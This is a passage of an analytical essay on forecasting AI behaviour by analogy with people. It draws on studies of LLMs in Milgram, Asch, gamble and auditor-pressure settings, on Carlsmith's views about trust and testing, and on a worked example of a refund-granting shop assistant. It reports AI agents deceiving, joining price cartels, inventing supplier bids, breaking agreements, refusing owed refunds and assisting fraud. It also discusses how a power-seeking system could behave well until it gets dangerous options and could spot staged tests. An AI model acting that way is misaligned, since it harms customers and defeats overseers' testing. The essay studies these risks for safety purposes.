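In the first row, the forecast gets worse as the network resembles people more closely, because the network behaves in ways the forecaster didn't expect of people. Someone who predicted that each of Milgram's first forty participants would stop early would have been right about 35% of them. The same prediction would be right 41% of the time for a network that matched those participants 80% of the time.

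The second form of the formula multiplies the two premises' advantages over a coin flip, so improving the weaker premise helps the forecast more. If accuracy about people is 0.7 and resemblance is 0.8, one more percentage point of accuracy about people adds 0.6 points to the forecast's accuracy, while one more point of resemblance adds 0.4. With more than two possible outcomes, the forecast is less accurate than the formula suggests, because two mistakes then rarely cancel out.

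Independence is a doubtful assumption, because the network may match people more often in some cases than in others. If $a$ is 0.7 and $b$ is 0.8 overall, the chance of a correct forecast can be anywhere from 50% to 90%. It is 90% if the network departs from people only where the forecaster was wrong about them, which could happen if networks behaved the way people imagine that people behave. It is 50% if the network always matches people where the forecaster was wrong about them, which could happen if networks reproduced the surprising things people really do.

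### Imagined people and recorded people

Imagined behaviour is what a forecaster thinks people would do, and recorded behaviour is what somebody observed them doing. If a good record exists for the situation, using it raises $a$ to nearly 1 and leaves $b$ unchanged. The forecast then rises from 62% to nearly 80%, and more evidence about people can't raise it above 80%.

Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025), in *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, give some idea of how large a record has to be. They used data from four studies of digital programmes for quitting smoking or improving wellbeing, and asked human raters and five open language models to predict how users would respond, for example how much effort a user with little confidence would make after getting feedback from a person. The best models generally did about as well as the raters, but both were often wrong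 about what users did. Between 40 and 200 real observations of each intervention were enough to give better estimates than either.

A language model's training text describes both real and imagined human behaviour. Textbooks report what Milgram's participants did, while novels and management guides mostly contain what their writers thought people do. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, found that models from 2024 leaned towards the imagined behaviour. They used almost 10,000 problems in which people had chosen between two gambles. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the perfectly rational rule of taking the gamble that pays more on average. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule and only 0.61 with people's choices, and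 its predictions for monkeys were closer to what the people did.

In a second experiment, GPT-4o inferred what someone liked from what they chose, and its inferences correlated with people's at 0.97. People who do this task tend to assume that the chooser is rational. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have learned how people expect one another to act. That is plausible, but nobody asked people to predict the choices between gambles, so the experiments don't show that people would have made the same mistakes as GPT-4o.

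Models are also more polite than real customers when they play customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite when it played a customer, compared with 15.3% of real customers' messages. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports a similar difference and says that models have the most trouble imitating frustrated customers, such as those in disputes after a sale.

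Other results look more like recorded behaviour. *PAVE* (2026) describes an experiment in which Aher and colleagues had models play Milgram's participants. The models gave escalating shocks, as the real participants had, although the psychiatrists had predicted that hardly anyone would. But Milgram's results are so famous that the models may have been repeating them from their training data.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested language models on Asch's conformity experiment, in which people go along with a group's plainly wrong answer about a third of the time. When the prompt presented the experiment as a routine task, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group. When the prompt named the experiment, the model followed the group 83.3% of the time, sometimes after stating the right answer. When invented symbols replaced the famous lines, the rate was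 39.2%. Two Llama models almost never conformed under either prompt. Bose notes that naming the experiment may simply have worked as an instruction to conform. Either way, 83.3% is more than twice the human rate, so the model reproduced the experiment's general finding, that people conform, better than it reproduced how often they do.

The answer may also depend on the kind of task. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models many experiments on economic and financial decisions. More advanced models had more human-like preferences, but in tasks about beliefs they often gave rational answers where people show biases.

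These results suggest that a model is most likely to reproduce a surprising human result when the prompt resembles the published account of it. In the unnamed Asch task, gpt-oss-120B did what most people would probably expect of themselves. So in a situation that doesn't resemble a famous experiment, imagining what we would do might predict a model's behavior better than it predicts people's. The evidence for this is thin, and much of it comes from older or smaller models.

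### Trusting people we predict badly

Some would reply that we predict people badly and still rely on them all the time, so poor forecasts can't be a good reason to distrust networks. Carlsmith, for example, is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, even if Bob has never had the chance. He reached that view without a theory of how Bob behaves in unusual situations.

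The reply is right that trust doesn't require detailed forecasts. But several other things support our trust in people, and networks have only some of them.

Bob has a track record, and a network can build up a longer one in a week because thousands of copies can work at once. But the old version's record may not predict how a new version behaves. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a model manages a vending business to make as much money as possible. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 behaved deceptively in it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that their successor behaved better, though it still joined price cartels. Less than two weeks later, a period in which an employee's character seldom changes much, the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described the newer Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier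 models.

Bob also has the same kind of brain and body as Carlsmith, and presumably finds killing as horrible as Carlsmith does. Saying the same of a network assumes that it resembles a human, so it can't support a forecast that was doubtful because of that assumption. Human writing may give a network part of what people share by having the same kind of brain and body. But Carlsmith accepts that the less human-like a system's motives are, the harder it is for people to predict how those motives will apply in a given case.

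Most people have too little power to do great harm. A dishonest clerk can empty one till before somebody notices, but copies of a model can make the same mistake in a thousand shops at once. Limited power is probably the easiest safeguard to recreate for networks, since developers can restrict what a system can spend, send or delete.

Institutions such as courts, audits and professional bodies work partly because people fear losing their money, jobs or freedom. Wang (2026) points out in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* that an AI agent has nothing to gain or lose. Checks that don't depend on fear, such as requiring a second signature, can still work. But people designed these checks around human weaknesses, and a model may have different ones.

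Carlsmith also distinguishes between trusting an AI system as much as a person in the same position and trusting it enough. He thinks the first may not be very hard to achieve for systems about as capable as people, because developers can test them far more thoroughly than anyone tests a person. Safety depends on the second, though, because someone might trust a friend with their life and still not want that friend to have the power to take over the world.

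### Measuring generalisation

A forecaster with access to the network can measure how it generalises instead of relying on the human analogy. Developers can run the same weights through ten thousand versions of a scene, changing one detail at a time, with no memory carried over between runs. Milgram couldn't usefully repeat his experiment on the same person, because they would remember the first time. Carlsmith imagines a button that displays a summary of a system's behaviour across every situation that developers can safely test. They could press it after each change to the training to learn what that change does. He suggests that ideas such as "integrity" and "narcissism" came from a much less systematic study of people.

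This kind of testing allows forecasts that an employer could not make about a job applicant. If a model misbehaves in none of $n$ independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its rate of misbehaviour is below about $3/n$, because $(1 - 3/n)^n \approx e^{-3} \approx 0.05$. For 10,000 tests, that is 0.03%. But the limit holds only for situations drawn from the same distribution as the tests, and forecasters usually care about new kinds of situation.

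Carlsmith's answer is to practise on new situations that are harmless. Suppose an AI system could do its tasks better by pressing a button that gives it more computing power, but its developers never want it to do so. They have never tested it with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They can train it not to press the button in other conversations, leaving out those with fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills, and then test it with each of these three groups. If it never presses the button in these tests, and isn't trying to mislead them, they have good reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans.

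A system's first opportunity to do serious harm is less like the situations it was tested in. Carlsmith advises raising a system's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, which would at least keep the system itself the same when it gets those options. Greater capability is likely to change its psychology more deeply and less predictably than new options do. He gives the example of a human brain emulated on a computer. Colleagues could get to know the emulated person well and then trust him with a risky job, but they shouldn't give him an intelligence-enhancing drug on the same day, because the drug might change the character they had tested.

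He admits this method has serious limits. A power-seeking system has a reason to behave well until it gets dangerous options, which makes evidence from earlier tests unreliable. Few scientists study something that is trying to mislead them. Researchers could stage a fake opportunity to seize power, but a clever system might recognise it and wait for a real one.

Even if a system is honest, developers can't test the first dangerous case in advance, because any situation they can test safely lacks what makes the real one dangerous. Harmless versions may not show, for example, whether power would corrupt the system. The range of safe tests also shrinks as systems become more capable, since a system that was good enough at manipulation might be dangerous even to talk to.

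Some alignment researchers conclude that safety shouldn't rest on detailed claims about how a system will generalise. They accept that a system may do its job badly in a new situation, and hope only to prevent it from doing something actively harmful. They don't think making networks generalise as people do is an especially promising way to do this, and they point out that it wouldn't rule out disasters that people can also cause, such as an accidental nuclear war.

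Others reply that a system with a very broad task, such as keeping the world stable, could cause a catastrophe through an innocent mistake unless it generalised as a person would. Both sides agree that narrow tasks such as playing Go don't require humanlike generalisation, so much depends on whether people can break broad tasks into narrow ones. For ordinary uses, the first side seems right to favour protections that still work when the forecast is wrong. But judging whether a protection is strong enough also requires a forecast, though a less detailed one.

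### An agreeable assistant with authority over money

Suppose developers trained an assistant partly on ratings from people who scored agreeable answers higher. A shop lets the assistant grant refunds and discounts, and the owner wants to know whether it will give too much away.

The owner might compare the assistant to an obliging clerk whom customers praised and the manager promoted. If the owner is 70% sure that such a clerk would be too generous, and 80% sure that the assistant will do as the clerk does, the forecast that the assistant will be too generous has a 62% chance of being right (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). Both percentages are guesses, and an agreeable character doesn't reliably predict what even a person will do on one occasion.

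For pressure over money, we can instead use experiments on auditors, who check companies' accounts. Wang summarises these experiments and compares their results with those of twelve configurations of recent models, including several versions of GPT-6 and Claude 5.5. Each model estimated an item in a company's accounts, then learned, without any new evidence or argument, that somebody thought the estimate was too high or too low.

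| Source of pressure | Human auditors | Models |
|---|---|---|
| A superior | More willing to approve a false balance | Average estimate shifted significantly in 9 of 12 configurations |
| A colleague of equal rank | No significant effect in the classic experiment | Shifted significantly in 7 of 12 |
| The client's finance chief, arguing for the company's figure | Often give way, up to a limit | GPT-6, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never gave way |
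| A hint of promotion or a job offer | Traditionally expected to give way more, recent evidence mixed | Gave way less |

The record of human behaviour would have helped the owner predict responses to the superior, but would have misled the owner about the colleague and the client. General agreeableness doesn't explain the results, since an agreeable model would have given way to the client too. The GPT-6 models and Opus 5.5 also moved almost entirely towards the more cautious estimate, whoever was asking.

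But real customers argue, and some persist. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. The shop lost money, and Anthropic reports that employees goaded the model into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Staff at The Wall Street Journal persuaded another AI agent to give away its entire stock, including a games console and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Someone who thought of the model as an obliging clerk would have predicted these results fairly well.

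The comparison with a clerk is much less useful for predicting the behavior of Claude Opus 5, which made a record average of $11,182 in Vending-Bench. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The office shop had an older model and real customers, so several things could explain the difference. One possibility is that training taught both models to pursue whatever measure of success seemed to apply, which was the approval of the person typing in the office and the bank balance in the simulation. If so, the owner needs to know which measure the assistant will pursue, and can't work that out from knowing that it is agreeable.

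Resisting a client in one experiment also doesn't show that a model is honest with money. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) lists assisting fraud among the failures found in leading models working as agents.

So the forecast has to depend on the assistant's instructions. If they stress happy customers, the assistant will probably give too much to people who keep arguing, as the analogy with an obliging clerk suggests. But if they stress profit, it may refuse refunds that the shop owes, which the analogy doesn't suggest.

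The owner can learn more by testing the assistant itself. It could begin by recommending refunds for a person to approve, and then grant small ones on its own. The model should stay the same throughout, and a new version should start from the beginning. Some testers should be real people, because simulated customers may be too polite to put much pressure on the assistant. The tests should also vary who is asking and whether the instructions mention profit.

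Andon Labs is running a much larger test of this kind. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company gave $100,000 and a corporate credit card to a Claude-based agent that runs a San Francisco shop with two human employees. The founders say they monitor every interaction.

Suppose the owner's testers make 1,000 improper pleas and none succeeds. The true rate is then probably below 0.3%, but the next 10,000 such pleas could still lead to up to 30 bad refunds, or more if real customers find arguments that the testers missed. A limit of $200 a day on refunds would cap that loss even if the forecast was wrong. The limit would not help customers whom the assistant wrongly refused, so someone would also have to check a sample of the refusals.
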